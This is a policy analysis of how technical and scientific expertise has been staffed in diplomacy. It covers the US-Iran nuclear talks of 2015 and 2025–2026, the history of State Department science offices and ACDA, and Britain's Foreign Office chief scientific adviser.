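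President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018. His second administration opened new talks with Iran in April 2025, but war broke out while they were under way, in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Critics have blamed the failure of the talks partly on the lack of nuclear experts on the US team.

### What the laboratories supplied

The State Department led the US delegation in 2013–2015, but most of the government's nuclear scientists work at the Energy Department's laboratories and weapons plants. Ernest Moniz, the nuclear physicist who was then energy secretary, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that experts at these sites had evaluated and developed technical proposals for the delegation. The sites he named included Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River.

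The laboratories also had equipment that no foreign ministry would own. A newspaper report carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2015) said that Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, had a classified replica of Iranian nuclear facilities. It contained centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and scientists sometimes used it to answer questions from the negotiators in Switzerland. A specialist who knew the site said the United States understood Iran's centrifuges much better as a result. Thousands of employees at nine laboratories worked on the talks, and they could do most of that work without leaving home or changing employer.

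Nearly all the American accounts of this work come from people who had a stake in the agreement. Moniz was asking sceptical senators to accept it. The Department of Energy wrote that Moniz, its secretary, had joined the talks because the agreement rested on "deep nuclear science and technology", and that the department was the main steward of American expertise in nuclear security. The American Institute of Physics reported that Moniz used the same phrase in a speech in Colorado, a week before Congress returned to consider legislation against the agreement (AIP 2015). Sahar Nowrouzzadeh, who worked on the talks for the US government, told Harvard's Belfer Center that the deal had an "incredibly strong scientific foundation", both in its limits on Iran and its arrangements for checking them. These accounts are good evidence that the laboratories did a great deal of work, but judging how much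 it mattered requires looking at particular clauses.

### From a one-year target to limits on centrifuges

Breakout time is how long Iran would need, working as fast as it could, to produce enough nuclear material for one weapon. It does not include the time needed to build the weapon. In 2015 the US government estimated it at two to three months. The Obama administration wanted at least a year, so that other countries would have time to notice and respond.

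The choice of a year was political, like the delegations' choice of a one-kiloton threshold in the test-ban talks.

The laboratories then had to turn the target into limits that inspectors could check. Breakout time depends on the number and efficiency of the centrifuges, how far the uranium has already been enriched, and how much of it Iran has in stock. The agreement has a limit for each:

- Iran could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, for ten years.
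- It could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent for 15 years.
- It could keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, or the equivalent in other forms, for 15 years.

Because breakout time depends on all three factors, negotiators could accept a few more centrifuges in return for a smaller stock, but somebody had to recalculate it for each package. Moniz told the Senate that the longer breakout time would last at least ten years, and the limit on centrifuges also runs for ten years.

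Breakout calculations of this kind cover only the facilities that inspectors know about, so a country with a secret plant could break out much faster. The agreement therefore also needed strong inspections. Ten years later, Moniz said that a new agreement would have to give "a very high degree of confidence" that Iran had no covert military programme (quoted in Chaffee, 2025, *Key JCPOA Negotiator Talks Prospects for New Deal*).

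### The redesign of the Arak reactor

Iran was building a research reactor near Arak that would have run on natural uranium and produced a good deal of plutonium, another material that can be used in weapons. Western governments wanted to prevent this, but Iran had invested years in the project and said it needed the reactor for medical isotopes.

Under the agreement, Iran would keep a reactor at Arak but rebuild it to a different design. The new reactor would run on low-enriched fuel at no more than 20 megawatts, half the original power, and would not produce weapons-grade plutonium in normal operation. Iran would make the old reactor vessel unusable and send the used fuel abroad. The agreement itself sets out the main parameters of the new core in an attachment.

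It is harder to say whose idea the redesign was. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had said in February 2014 that Iran could alter the design to produce less plutonium. That April, four Princeton physicists proposed low-enriched fuel and lower power in *Arms Control Today*. The laboratories probably had the narrower job of checking that a particular core would work and would produce as little plutonium as the negotiators expected. Governments still needed that check before signing, because a journal article alone was hardly enough to rely on.

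### What changed when Moniz joined

Moniz joined the negotiations in February 2015. The talks had reached a standstill before he took a more central role, according to a Harvard Gazette report (2016) on a lecture he gave. He began working directly with Salehi, who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Moniz had been a professor. The negotiators announced the outline of a deal in Lausanne on 2 April, about six weeks after he arrived.

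Moniz explained the progress partly by rank. He told the radio programme The World (*Of course two MIT alums got the ball rolling*, 2015) that he and Salehi were roughly the heads of their governments' main nuclear organisations, and that this helped them resolve technical questions. This seems a more convincing explanation than their MIT connection, which journalists liked. The laboratories had already been supplying analysis before Moniz joined the talks. Like an adviser sitting behind a diplomat, he could understand that analysis without having it explained, but he could also order more of it and speak for the president's cabinet when he accepted or refused a proposal.

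Other explanations weaken the case for Moniz's influence. Trita Parsi, who led the National Iranian American Council and followed the talks in Switzerland, said the United States had sent Moniz largely because Iran had brought Salehi. If so, part of Moniz's value was that he matched Salehi, and Iran's decision to send a senior scientist may have mattered as much as the American decision to do the same. The negotiators also faced a deadline at the end of March, and deadlines usually speed up talks.

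Two weeks before the deadline, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *What Do U.S. Negotiating Team Changes Mean for Iran Nuclear Talks?* argued that the remaining issues were less technical and that Moniz's diplomatic skill was unproven. Moniz had described his job as settling the technical questions so that "we can uncouple that part from the political dimensions". The think tank was probably right that he could not settle the politics, but ministers find it easier to bargain over sanctions once they know which nuclear limits are workable.

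The laboratories clearly reach the second of the four levels of evidence, because their kind of calculation is visible in the text. Moniz may reach the fourth, but the best evidence for that is his own account and the timing.

### Who went to the talks in 2025 and 2026

Steve Witkoff, a property developer whom Trump had made a special envoy, led the US side when talks began in Oman on 12 April 2025. Experts from the two governments began meeting about two weeks later. Michael Anton, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the American group, which included officials from the State and Treasury departments. His Iranian counterpart, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, had worked on the 2015 agreement. *Technical team reportedly not to attend Iran-US talks*, from the Iranian news site Tabnak, relayed a CNN report that the American group would miss one round in Oman because only senior officials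 would be talking.

When talks resumed in February 2026, Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, joined Witkoff. On 26 February, Witkoff and Kushner met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Geneva. Britain's national security adviser, Jonathan Powell, was in the building as an adviser. The Guardian's *UK security adviser who attended US-Iran talks judged deal was within reach* reported that his presence reflected widespread concern about the Americans' expertise. According to the Turkish news site Harici, a former official told the Guardian that the envoys had brought no US technical team. They had invited Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Grossi had access to expertise, but his agency would have had to verify any agreement, so he could hardly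 act as one side's technical adviser.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran two days after the Geneva meeting, before technical talks planned for the following week. The criticism continued after the April ceasefire. The United States sent about 300 people, led by Vice President JD Vance, to talks in Islamabad that month, but Fortune (2026) reported that the negotiating delegation still had no nuclear technical expert. It also repeated a claim by Iranian sources that Araghchi had explained the difference between an enrichment facility and a reactor to Witkoff several times. Those sources had an obvious motive to embarrass Witkoff.

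Robert Einhorn, a former US official who had worked on the earlier talks, described them to Time (2026) as a "methodical, deliberative interagency process". He used Trump's demand for no enrichment to show why experts were needed. The demand could mean removing all the equipment that supports enrichment, and it could also cover exporting or diluting the highly enriched uranium that Iran already had, about 440 kg. Negotiators need to understand the difference to specify what they are asking for.

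The Jerusalem Post reported that when Reuters asked the White House about the worries of eight European diplomats, a spokeswoman said that Trump had a record of good deals and would accept only one that put America first. She did not address staffing. In June, the newspaper also reported, US officials told the news site Axios that several nuclear experts had travelled to Oman with Witkoff and Kushner before the war. That conflicts with the claim that the administration used no experts at all, but not necessarily with the former official's account, which concerned Geneva. Experts may well have attended some rounds and missed the last one before the war.

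### Witkoff's account of the Geneva offer

The most detailed criticism is Kelsey Davenport's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control. The association obtained recordings or transcripts of briefings that Witkoff gave reporters on 28 February and 3 March, and Davenport compared his statements with the IAEA's reports.

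Many of the errors concern the Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States supplied in the 1960s and which makes medical isotopes. Witkoff said that Iran was secretly stockpiling fuel there to bring it closer to weapons grade. The IAEA had openly counted this fuel, which was 45.5 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, enough to run the reactor for seven or eight years. It was already in fuel assemblies, and Iran would have had to convert it back into gas before enriching it further. Witkoff also said, wrongly, that enrichment took place at the reactor, and he called Iran's enrichment sites "industrial reactors".

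These mistakes affected Witkoff's reading of the Iranian offer. Iran had proposed to stop enriching for several years and then resume on a scale that matched the needs of its planned reactors, without building up a stock of enriched gas. Witkoff concluded that the reactors were a pretence and that the plan was designed to cut two months from the breakout time. Davenport could not see how he got that figure. Witkoff also seems to have ignored the offer not to accumulate uranium, although breakout time depends partly on the size of the stock. A laboratory specialist could have pointed this out during the meeting.

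Witkoff also took Iran's refusal of free reactor fuel as a sign of bad faith. Iran has long treated enrichment as a sovereign right, and American fuel would have required a cooperation agreement that Congress could block. A diplomat experienced in the subject, even one with no training in physics, would have expected the refusal.

Witkoff gave both briefings after the attack had begun, when he had reason to make the Iranian offer look dishonest, so some of his statements may have been advocacy rather than confusion. Davenport had not seen the written proposal and relied on officials' descriptions of it, and her organisation opposed the war. But the errors about reactors and centrifuges are easy to check, and several did not help Witkoff's case, which suggests that he did not know the facts.

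Davenport thinks Witkoff's reports probably contributed to Trump's belief that Iran was not serious. She also thinks Trump had probably decided on war by the end of the Geneva round, and that almost nothing short of Iranian capitulation would have prevented it. On WBUR (2026), a US public radio station, the journalist Edward Wong mentioned a similar argument, that the content of Iran's offer made no difference if the Americans had not come to negotiate over the nuclear programme.

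### The laboratories return

On 4 June 2026 Witkoff and Kushner went to Oak Ridge to prepare for new nuclear talks. TMTPost, a Chinese news site summarizing the Axios report, said the administration had formed a technical team of about 100 nuclear experts. US officials said many of the experts had taken part in the talks before the war. The team was to work on limits to enrichment, the disposal of Iran's nuclear material and a way to verify compliance, according to the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor (2026).

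Eleven years after the 2015 agreement, and under a president who had rejected it, the Energy Department could still assemble a large team within weeks of a decision. The laboratories had kept the skills because they need them for their own work, whether or not diplomats ask for help. Governments would find it harder to assemble such a team for frontier AI, because private companies hold most of the knowledge.

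The new team had little chance to show what it could do. Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, and technical talks opened in Switzerland five days later. Naharnet's *Iran says technical talks with US in Switzerland have concluded* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to form four working groups, including one on nuclear affairs. Iran cancelled the next session, planned for 28 June. An Iranian official blamed US strikes on the two previous nights and American delays in meeting the memorandum's terms, according to Xinhua's *Iran-U.S. technical talks not scheduled for this week* (2026). Indirect technical talks followed in Qatar, but the ceasefire collapsed in July.

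Contacts through mediators resumed in September. Aydogan (2026) wrote in *Vice President Vance leads quiet push for new US-Iran deal* that by early November Vance and the mediators were discussing a working-level technical meeting. An Iranian technical delegation visited Qatar later that month. On 20 November, Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the talks had made no significant progress and that Trump would not decide on his next step until the new year. The main dispute was over Iran's stock of enriched uranium, according to *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (Webindia123, 2026).

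### How much the comparison can show

The American talks with Iran that drew on the national laboratories and a physicist in the cabinet produced an agreement. The later talks, conducted by two envoys from the property business, led to war. Too much else had changed between them for the staffing to explain the different outcomes.

Obama's negotiators accepted some enrichment and asked how much was tolerable, a question that laboratories can help to answer, but by February 2026 the White House was demanding no enrichment, the dismantling of Iran's facilities and the removal of its enriched gas. The American aim had also been unstable, and scientists cannot work out limits without knowing what the limits are for. In April 2025 Witkoff suggested that Iran might keep low-level enrichment and said a day later that it had to eliminate the programme, according to *In Sharp Reversal, Trump’s Envoy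 Rejects Tehran’s Right to Uranium Enrichment* by the Middle East Forum, an advocacy group that favours a hard line on Iran.

Iran's programme had grown as well. Davenport cites IAEA figures for June 2025 of about 6,000 kg of uranium enriched up to 5 per cent, 184 kg up to 20 per cent and 441 kg up to 60 per cent. Michigan Public (2026) reported that by February 2026 Iran was also refusing to let inspectors visit the sites bombed the previous June. Even an excellent technical team would then have been partly guessing about Iran's stock of material, which had been fairly well known in 2015.

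Iran also had less reason to trust an American promise, since the United States had left one agreement and bombed Iranian sites during talks on the next. The negotiators had less time as well. The 2015 agreement came about 20 months after the interim deal of November 2013, whereas the talks of spring 2025 lasted 62 days and those of February 2026 lasted 22.

Comparing talks within 2026 gives a slightly better test, because the president and his envoys stayed the same while the number of experts rose. The June talks still failed, for reasons unrelated to centrifuges. This comparison is also imperfect, because the war had intervened, but it suggests that more experts would not have been enough.

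Better staffing in Geneva could have improved the advice that reached Trump. Experts might have told him that the offer not to accumulate uranium was valuable and that the research reactor was a minor issue, but they would not necessarily have recommended a deal. Davenport herself judged the proposal too weak to be an effective barrier to a weapon, because it allowed enrichment up to 20 per cent with advanced centrifuges and relied on an overambitious plan for new reactors. Powell thought that there was a basis for agreement but that Iran had not yet gone far enough on inspections.

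## Scientists in the US State Department, 1950–2024

The physicists who helped the State Department with Iran worked for another department, but since 1950 the State Department has also tried to keep scientists on its own staff. It has built up that staff several times and then lost much of it. The department's employees belong to two career systems. Foreign Service officers are diplomats who rotate between posts, while civil servants usually stay in Washington, sometimes in one job for ten years or more. Most of the department's technical specialists have been civil servants or temporary appointees.

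### Science attachés, 1950–1966

In 1947 the department placed a small group of scientists in its London embassy to continue the wartime exchange of research with Britain. *The Establishment of the Science Function in the US Department of State* (Susser, 2012) reports that more than a dozen served there, for up to two years each. The department then asked Lloyd Berkner, who later chaired the panel on hidden nuclear tests, to study how science affected its work.

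In 1950 Berkner recommended a science adviser in Washington and attachés in some fifteen embassies outside the communist world. He listed many duties for them, including collecting information, helping American scientists abroad and bringing science into foreign policy, but did not say which mattered most. *The Science Attaché Program*, Lexow's critical 1966 account for US intelligence officers, describes the programme's later history as largely a conflict over which duties should come first.

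The adviser's office opened in February 1951 under Joseph Koepfli of the California Institute of Technology, who reported directly to the under secretary. More than 14 scientists went to embassies, where they stayed for 15 months on average. One of them was Hans Clarke, a Columbia University biochemist who had coordinated American and British research on penicillin during the Second World War.

Five years later almost nothing of the programme remained. Koepfli went back to his university in July 1953, and his acting successor resigned the following February. The department's budget was shrinking, and Lexow adds that it had trouble finding recruits. In 1955 a government commission made recruiting harder by publicly recommending that the CIA take over collecting scientific intelligence and appoint the attachés itself, because eminent scientists did not want to be taken for spies. When the last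 attachés came home at the end of 1955, the department did not replace them, and by 1956 its whole science staff was one diplomat and two secretaries. The short appointments had made the programme easy to close, since the department did not have to dismiss anyone.

In the summer of 1957 the department decided to rebuild. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made the matter urgent. The president's science adviser supported the revival, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles appointed the chemist Wallace Brode as his own science adviser in January 1958. Seven attachés took up posts that December, and by January 1965 there were 23 in 17 embassies.

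The attachés were again mostly scientists from universities and laboratories, serving two-year appointments. Lexow thought an attaché was only beginning to understand the government's priorities when his term ended. Few ambassadors seem to have directed their attachés closely, and one attaché said he spent all his time helping American and local scientists. Lexow suggested a small corps of career scientists in the Foreign Service, although he admitted that they would gradually lose their scientific competence away from the laboratory.

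Lexow judged the attachés by their value to intelligence, so his criticism is weaker evidence about how useful they were to diplomats. Susser thinks they were mainly useful for recognising what foreign research might mean for US policy. An attaché might report, for example, that another country was developing a synthetic substitute for an American export, or that new work in oceanography affected the US position on the law of the sea. These examples show what kind of reports the attachés wrote, but not whether any of them changed a decision.

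### A bureau that Congress created

The department gave its science office the status of a bureau in 1965, but by January 1966 the director's post had been empty for more than a year. In October 1973 Congress passed a law, which the department had not actively sought, ordering it to create a Bureau of Oceans and International Environmental and Scientific Affairs. The new bureau's mandate included fisheries, population, space technology and atomic energy.

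The bureau opened a year later with 66 people. Congress had created it but could not make the rest of the department consult it. William Nierenberg, a prominent scientist and leading candidate to run it, said that nobody in the department was really interested in it. Dixy Lee Ray, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, took the job in January 1975 and resigned in June. She told President Ford that "the Bureau can do little but acquiesce in the policies set by others". By 1976 the bureau had 113 people, but a review by Keith Glennan that December found it seriously understaffed.

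Glennan's review was one of many. The National Academies' *Selected Studies on Science, Technology, and Foreign Affairs* lists studies by the department or its training institute from 1950, 1976, 1984 and 1991, among others.

Unlike the first attaché programme, the bureau lasted, probably because it had its own legal mandate and many of its specialists were civil servants with no fixed departure date. By 2015 it had 200 positions and a core budget of $34 million.

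### Promotion and the end of the science track

Foreign Service officers once had a separate career track for science and technology. It never had more than about 30 members, and the department abolished it in the 1990s. In the mid-1990s, the department also gave almost all its embassy science counsellor posts to diplomats with weak scientific backgrounds. These facts come from *The Pervasive Role of Science, Technology, and Health in Foreign Policy* (1999), a study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies.

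The Council regarded both steps as serious setbacks, but it did not want the track restored. Diplomats had seen the track's members as specialists outside the mainstream of foreign policy and therefore poor candidates for senior posts. Because the track had so few members, it also received few of the available promotions. Even after the track was abolished, the Council heard of scientifically able diplomats whose colleagues had discouraged them from staying in science posts because this might harm their chances of promotion.

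The Council recommended that every diplomat learn some science and that the department keep a smaller number of specialists. To change the incentives, it suggested requiring candidates for ambassador or deputy ambassador to first complete a posting on science or another global issue, and putting people with scientific experience on promotion panels.

During the 1990s the share of diplomats among the science bureau's professional staff fell from 70 to 30 per cent, as the bureau hired civil servants for specialised work. The civil servants could retain knowledge for a decade, but they held posts in which diplomats might have learned the subject. The Council wanted diplomats to take over more of these jobs in time, after training. That would have spread scientific knowledge more widely, but the bureau would have been more likely to lose it when diplomats rotated to their next posts.

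By 2015 the National Research Council had seen only limited progress. Its report *Diplomacy for the 21st Century* (2015) estimated that several hundred of the department's 11,000 civil servants, probably fewer than one in ten, had the technical skill their current jobs required. The committee made this estimate itself because the department had no readily available figures. The estimate cannot be used to measure growth since 1999, when the Council counted jobs rather than skills and found about 200 positions in Washington that were mainly about science, technology or health.

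The Council again reported a widespread belief that working on technical subjects could slow a diplomat's promotion. The belief was rational if the regional bureaus, which manage relations with particular countries, controlled the most attractive postings, as the Council said they did. In the civil service, the obstacle was the government's personnel rules, which did not accept a degree in science or engineering as sufficient education for jobs classified as "foreign affairs", so an office that wanted to keep a scientist could be unable to hire them.

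### The science adviser's office after 1999

Congress responded to the 1999 study within months by requiring the Secretary of State to appoint a senior science and technology adviser. The first was Norman Neureiter, an organic chemist who had been a science officer in Bonn and Warsaw and later a vice president of Texas Instruments. Three more scientists held the post between 2004 and 2014. They served for two years, and later rules allowed an optional third. The post stayed empty for a long time after three of the four departures.

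The adviser had little access to the Secretary. The law placed an under secretary between them, and the adviser did not routinely see policy papers on scientific subjects before they went to senior officials. The office did not appear on the department's formal organisation chart. In December 2014 it had ten positions, of which only two were ordinary civil service posts and four were for fellows and a student intern. It had no money of its own except for travel.

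The Council recommended that the adviser have the rank of assistant secretary, like the department's chief economist, so that the adviser could comment on papers before leaders made a decision. It defended the short terms because they brought in new ideas and knowledge of current research, and it rejected a proposal to tie each appointment to a Secretary of State's tenure because this would make scientific advice look political. It considered the long vacancies a separate problem that the department could fix.

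The office's clearest achievements were programmes. It set up a fellowship for university professors, led the work on a difficult science agreement with Pakistan for several years, and helped arrange scientific visits to Iran and Cuba. The Council praised this work, which shows that the office was good at making connections but not that it changed what American negotiators sought or accepted. An internal inspection in 2005 found that the adviser's office and the science bureau sometimes competed, and that neither was clear about its role. Their relations improved much later, when the fourth adviser and the head of the bureau began meeting every week.

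### Fellows

Fellowships bring in scientists faster than permanent hiring does. According to Ruffini and Bonnafous-Boucher, the department has six programmes:

| Programme | Usual number in the department | Term |
|---|---|---|
| American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | about 40 | up to two years |
| Jefferson Science Fellows | 5 | one year |
| American Society of Mechanical Engineers | 1 | one year |
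| American Institute of Physics | 1 | one year |
| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers | 1 | one year |
| Georgetown Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 1 | one year |

That makes about 50 fellows at a time. Some of the programmes are 40 years old, and together they have more than 1,000 alumni. The AAAS also places fellows in Congress and other agencies. Its *Program History* gives a total of 281 for 2024–25, so the State Department hosts about one in seven of them. In 2014 the department had 30 AAAS fellows and took up to a dozen Jefferson fellows a year.

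The Council reported that about 70 former AAAS fellows had become civil servants or diplomats in the department over the previous 25 years, or around three a year. That is 7 per cent of all 1,000 alumni, but the rate for AAAS fellows is probably higher, because the 1,000 was counted a decade later and includes Jefferson fellows, who are usually tenured professors and were unlikely to stay. In 2014 the Secretary's science adviser, the head of the science bureau and the deputy director of the department's training institute were all former AAAS fellows.

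The best study of whether fellowships keep people in government, *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), covers other schemes. It followed 2,141 fellows and unsuccessful finalists from four US programmes, the largest government one being the Presidential Management Fellows. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job, and a smaller gap remained eight years after the programme began. Comparing fellows with finalists helps separate the effect of the fellowship from the motivation that led people to apply.

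The result is hard to apply to scientists at the State Department for three reasons. Linos and her colleagues counted any job in federal, state or local government, so a fellow who left one agency for another still counted as a success. Some of the programmes let an agency hire its fellows directly at the end, but AAAS fellows could run into the rule about science degrees. And 57 per cent of the unsuccessful finalists also worked in government at some point, so many of the fellows who stay might have entered government without a fellowship.

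There is less evidence about what the fellows changed. The Council found "deep satisfaction" with AAAS fellows throughout the department, but it based this on informal feedback and called for an in-depth evaluation. Regular evaluations of the Jefferson fellows were positive. A manager's satisfaction shows that a fellow was useful, but not that the fellow changed US instructions to negotiators. The fellowships clearly reach only the first of the four levels of evidence.

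The department also makes little use of its former fellows. Jefferson fellows promise to remain available for five years after they return to their universities, and many are disappointed when the department doesn't contact them. The Council attributed the lack of contact to officials' daily workload. Exceptions included a chemist from Maryland who worked on infectious diseases at the Moscow embassy for one to three months a year over several years. Such arrangements would cost little compared with a new post and would partly make up for the short terms.

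### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

From 1961 the United States kept many of its arms control specialists in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), outside the State Department. Secretary of State Dean Rusk supported this. In 2008 a former ACDA general counsel told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that Rusk had said disarmament involved "a wealth of technical, scientific, and military problems", many of them outside his department's normal work. The agency could recruit some specialists under a special hiring authority, and its director could take a disagreement with the Secretary of State to the president.

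ACDA provides the best evidence in this history that in-house specialists affected a negotiation. In the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, it led the framing of the US options and provided the staff support. Framing options comes close to shaping a government's position, the third level of evidence. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, a Washington think tank's review from just before the treaty opened for signature in January 1993, says there would probably have been no treaty to sign without ACDA's pressure, expertise and institutional memory, but this is the think tank's judgement.

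The same review found that foreign governments were turning to ACDA less and less, and that its research funding had fallen sharply since the 1960s and 1970s. According to *Arms control agency faces uncertain future*, an article in Chemical and Engineering News, the agency's standing had risen and fallen with the prominence of its director. After the Republicans won the 1994 elections, ACDA was "under attack and crippled", according to Stephen Ledogar, then the US ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. His account appears in ADST's *ACDA USIA Merger into State End of an Era* (2016), a collection of oral histories.

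Congress abolished the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in a 1998 law, and its staff and functions moved into the State Department in April 1999. John Holum, its last director, negotiated the terms. He wanted to protect the specialists' careers and to give the new under secretary for arms control the same direct line to the president that the agency's director had. The department's negotiators found the second demand almost laughable. In *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*, Holum recalls that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright agreed to it in a car after the two had argued opposite sides at a White House meeting, because she thought this had worked well.

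The arrangement depended heavily on two people and did not last long without them. John Bolton, who became under secretary in 2001, was sceptical of formal arms control treaties and, in Holum's account, relied on officials who shared his views while other offices languished. The new administration also dismissed the department's entire outside panel of scientific advisers on arms control, according to the panel's chairman, the physicist Richard Garwin, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001).

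Holum cites the nuclear cooperation agreement with India, which the United States negotiated from 2005 to 2007, as an example of what was lost. The department's nonproliferation specialists objected because India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty. The department's leaders wanted closer relations with India, and the specialists no longer had a separate route to the White House. Holum admits that the deal would almost certainly have gone ahead anyway, but thinks the United States might have obtained a promise that India would eventually disarm. This is a guess, and Holum had spent years defending the agency.

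### The reorganisation of 2005–2006

The merger had produced three bureaus, for arms control, nonproliferation and verification. In 2004 the department's inspector general found that they duplicated each other's work and competed unproductively. Some arms control staff were embarrassed by how little they had to do, while the nonproliferation staff had too much. So there was a case for change, and in 2005 the department merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and enlarged the verification bureau.

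*State Department* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, shows that the reorganisation barely reduced the number of positions, from 440 in 2004 to 434 in 2008, but experienced staff left. The office that dealt with the IAEA and the Nonproliferation Treaty lost 9 of its 14 staff, which limited its ability to follow the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. In fiscal year 2006, 12 per cent of the new bureau's permanent civil servants left, compared with an average of about 8 per cent across the department.

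The way officials carried out the change probably made this worse. They gave the work to a panel that at first consisted only of political appointees, none of whom knew much about reorganising an office. The panel chose acting office directors before the job descriptions were final. The Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok* reports that the panel filled five of twelve such posts with people who were not career civil servants from the two merged bureaus, passing over staff with more than 20 years' experience. The association favours arms control and distrusted Bolton's circle, but GAO also recorded staff complaints about favouritism and a collapse in morale. GAO could not measure the total loss of expertise because the department had never set a target for keeping experienced staff.

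GAO also found that in 2004 and 2005 about 12 per cent of diplomats in the nonproliferation bureau won promotion each year, against an average of 40 per cent in the regional bureaus. In the merged bureau, only two diplomats won promotion between 2006 and 2008. The department objected that such comparisons are misleading because promotion boards consider five years of work, not just the latest posting. The low rates may also reflect weaker candidates choosing these jobs. But diplomats were avoiding the jobs. In 2008, 28 per cent of Foreign Service positions in the reorganised bureaus were vacant, up from 17 per cent in 2004, partly because the department needed to staff posts in Iraq and Afghanistan.

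A State Department task force proposed requiring diplomats to have experience in a bureau that deals with a subject rather than a region before entering the senior ranks. The National Research Council had suggested much the same in 1999. By March 2009 the department had not acted on the task force's proposal.

In *Organizing for Arms Control*, Ratz (2013) concluded from case studies and interviews that the loss of ACDA had weakened the government's analysis and decisions, and he recommended a new independent agency. Holum agreed with the diagnosis and thought a subject expert could learn to negotiate more easily than a generalist on a three-year rotation could master arms control.

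However, the merged department negotiated the New START treaty with Russia, which Holum himself counted as a major achievement. In 2015 the National Research Council found that the bureaus handling defence-related subjects still had more than 100 technically oriented staff with science or engineering degrees, many with decades of experience. But many of those who had come from ACDA were by then eligible to retire, and the Council warned that rigid civil service rules made it difficult to recruit successors.

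ACDA's special hiring authority, which passed to the department with the merger, was meant for this problem. In 1999 the Council urged the department to use it widely, generally for terms of one to four years. Continuing complaints about hiring suggest that it did not solve the problem, and people hired for such short terms would soon have left anyway. Shortly before the department's layoffs in July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, commented on another plan to reorganise the arms control offices. It was worried about losing the people, not about the new structure.

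## One senior post: Britain's chief scientific adviser and Denmark's technology ambassador

Britain and Denmark each gave one senior person a more prominent role than the US State Department gave its science adviser. The British Foreign Office has had a chief scientific adviser since August 2009. In 2017 Denmark sent an ambassador to the technology industry, because its government thought the largest of these companies mattered to the country as much as foreign states did.

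### A professor in the Foreign Office

The first British adviser was David Clary, a theoretical chemist who was also president of Magdalen College, Oxford. Robin Grimes, a nuclear energy specialist from Imperial College London, took over in February 2013, according to the government announcement *Professor Robin Grimes appointed as Foreign Office Chief Scientific Adviser*. People in such posts tend to be active scientists who come on secondment or work part time, according to S4D4C's *Chief Science Advisers*. They can keep up with research and they know whom to call, but they have less time for the ministry.

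Clary joined a ministry with very few scientists. In October 2011 he told an audience in Cambridge that only 70 of its 15,000 staff were trained scientists or mathematicians, according to Dunstan's *Science and Innovation in Foreign Policy*. He also had few resources of his own. He told Le Guillou in *A Day in the Life*, an interview for a student magazine, that some departments had a large budget and staff for science, but the Foreign Office put more emphasis on influence with other countries. His main role was to connect researchers with diplomats.

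Abroad, the adviser could call on the Science and Innovation Network, Britain's corps of science attachés. It had 90 officers in more than 30 countries, according to *Deborah Bronnert*, a diplomat's account published by Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). The adviser did not command them, and S4D4C describes the coordination as "soft". Much of their work was arranging research partnerships, for example with India on solar and water technology and with Brazil on biofuels. Such projects benefit British scientists and may improve relations with the other country, but they do not help a negotiator judge whether a proposal is technically sound. The ministry has since relaunched the network with "technology" in its name, according to RUSI's *From SINners to SaiNTs*.

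The adviser was also supposed to make sure that the ministry's work on key issues underwent proper scientific challenge (Grimes and Hennessey, 2015, *Why Science Is in the Diplomatic Tool Kit*). There are few public examples of this. When Le Guillou asked Clary for the highlight of his time in the post, Clary named a speech he had persuaded the Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, to give at the Royal Society. It compared the changes in science and in foreign affairs during the twentieth century. Clary clearly had access to the minister, but such a speech does not change what Britain asks for in a negotiation.

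A stronger example of Grimes's influence comes from Japan, which had to dismantle the Fukushima nuclear power station after the March 2011 accident. He worked with the attachés in Tokyo and several British agencies to influence Japan's research strategy for the task, according to UK Science and Innovation Network's *SIN helps Japanese Government revamp its efforts and prioritise nuclear R&D* (2016). The network was describing its own success, and one of its aims was to win a leading role for British researchers and businesses. If the account is right, Grimes helped to change another government's research plans, though this did not involve a British negotiating position.

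The public record probably leaves out some of the adviser's work. Clary said that counter-proliferation and counter-terrorism were major concerns of the ministry, but that confidentiality prevented him from saying much about them.

### Who advised the Tokyo embassy in 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima nuclear plant. The British government had to decide within days whether to evacuate its embassy and its citizens from Tokyo, more than 200 km away. It followed scientific advice and kept the embassy open. That advice came from outside the Foreign Office, so the accident is a weaker case for having a scientist in a foreign ministry than it might appear.

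Prime Minister David Cameron's emergency committee put the question to Sir John Beddington, the chief scientific adviser to the whole government. He called together the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel the government assembles in a crisis. *JB's advice about Fukushima* (Thomas, 2013), a message to a mailing list on system safety, reproduces the minutes of SAGE's first meeting, on 13 March. Health officials, the nuclear safety regulator, the National Nuclear Laboratory and the Met Office, Britain's weather service, took part, but the minutes list nobody from the Foreign Office.

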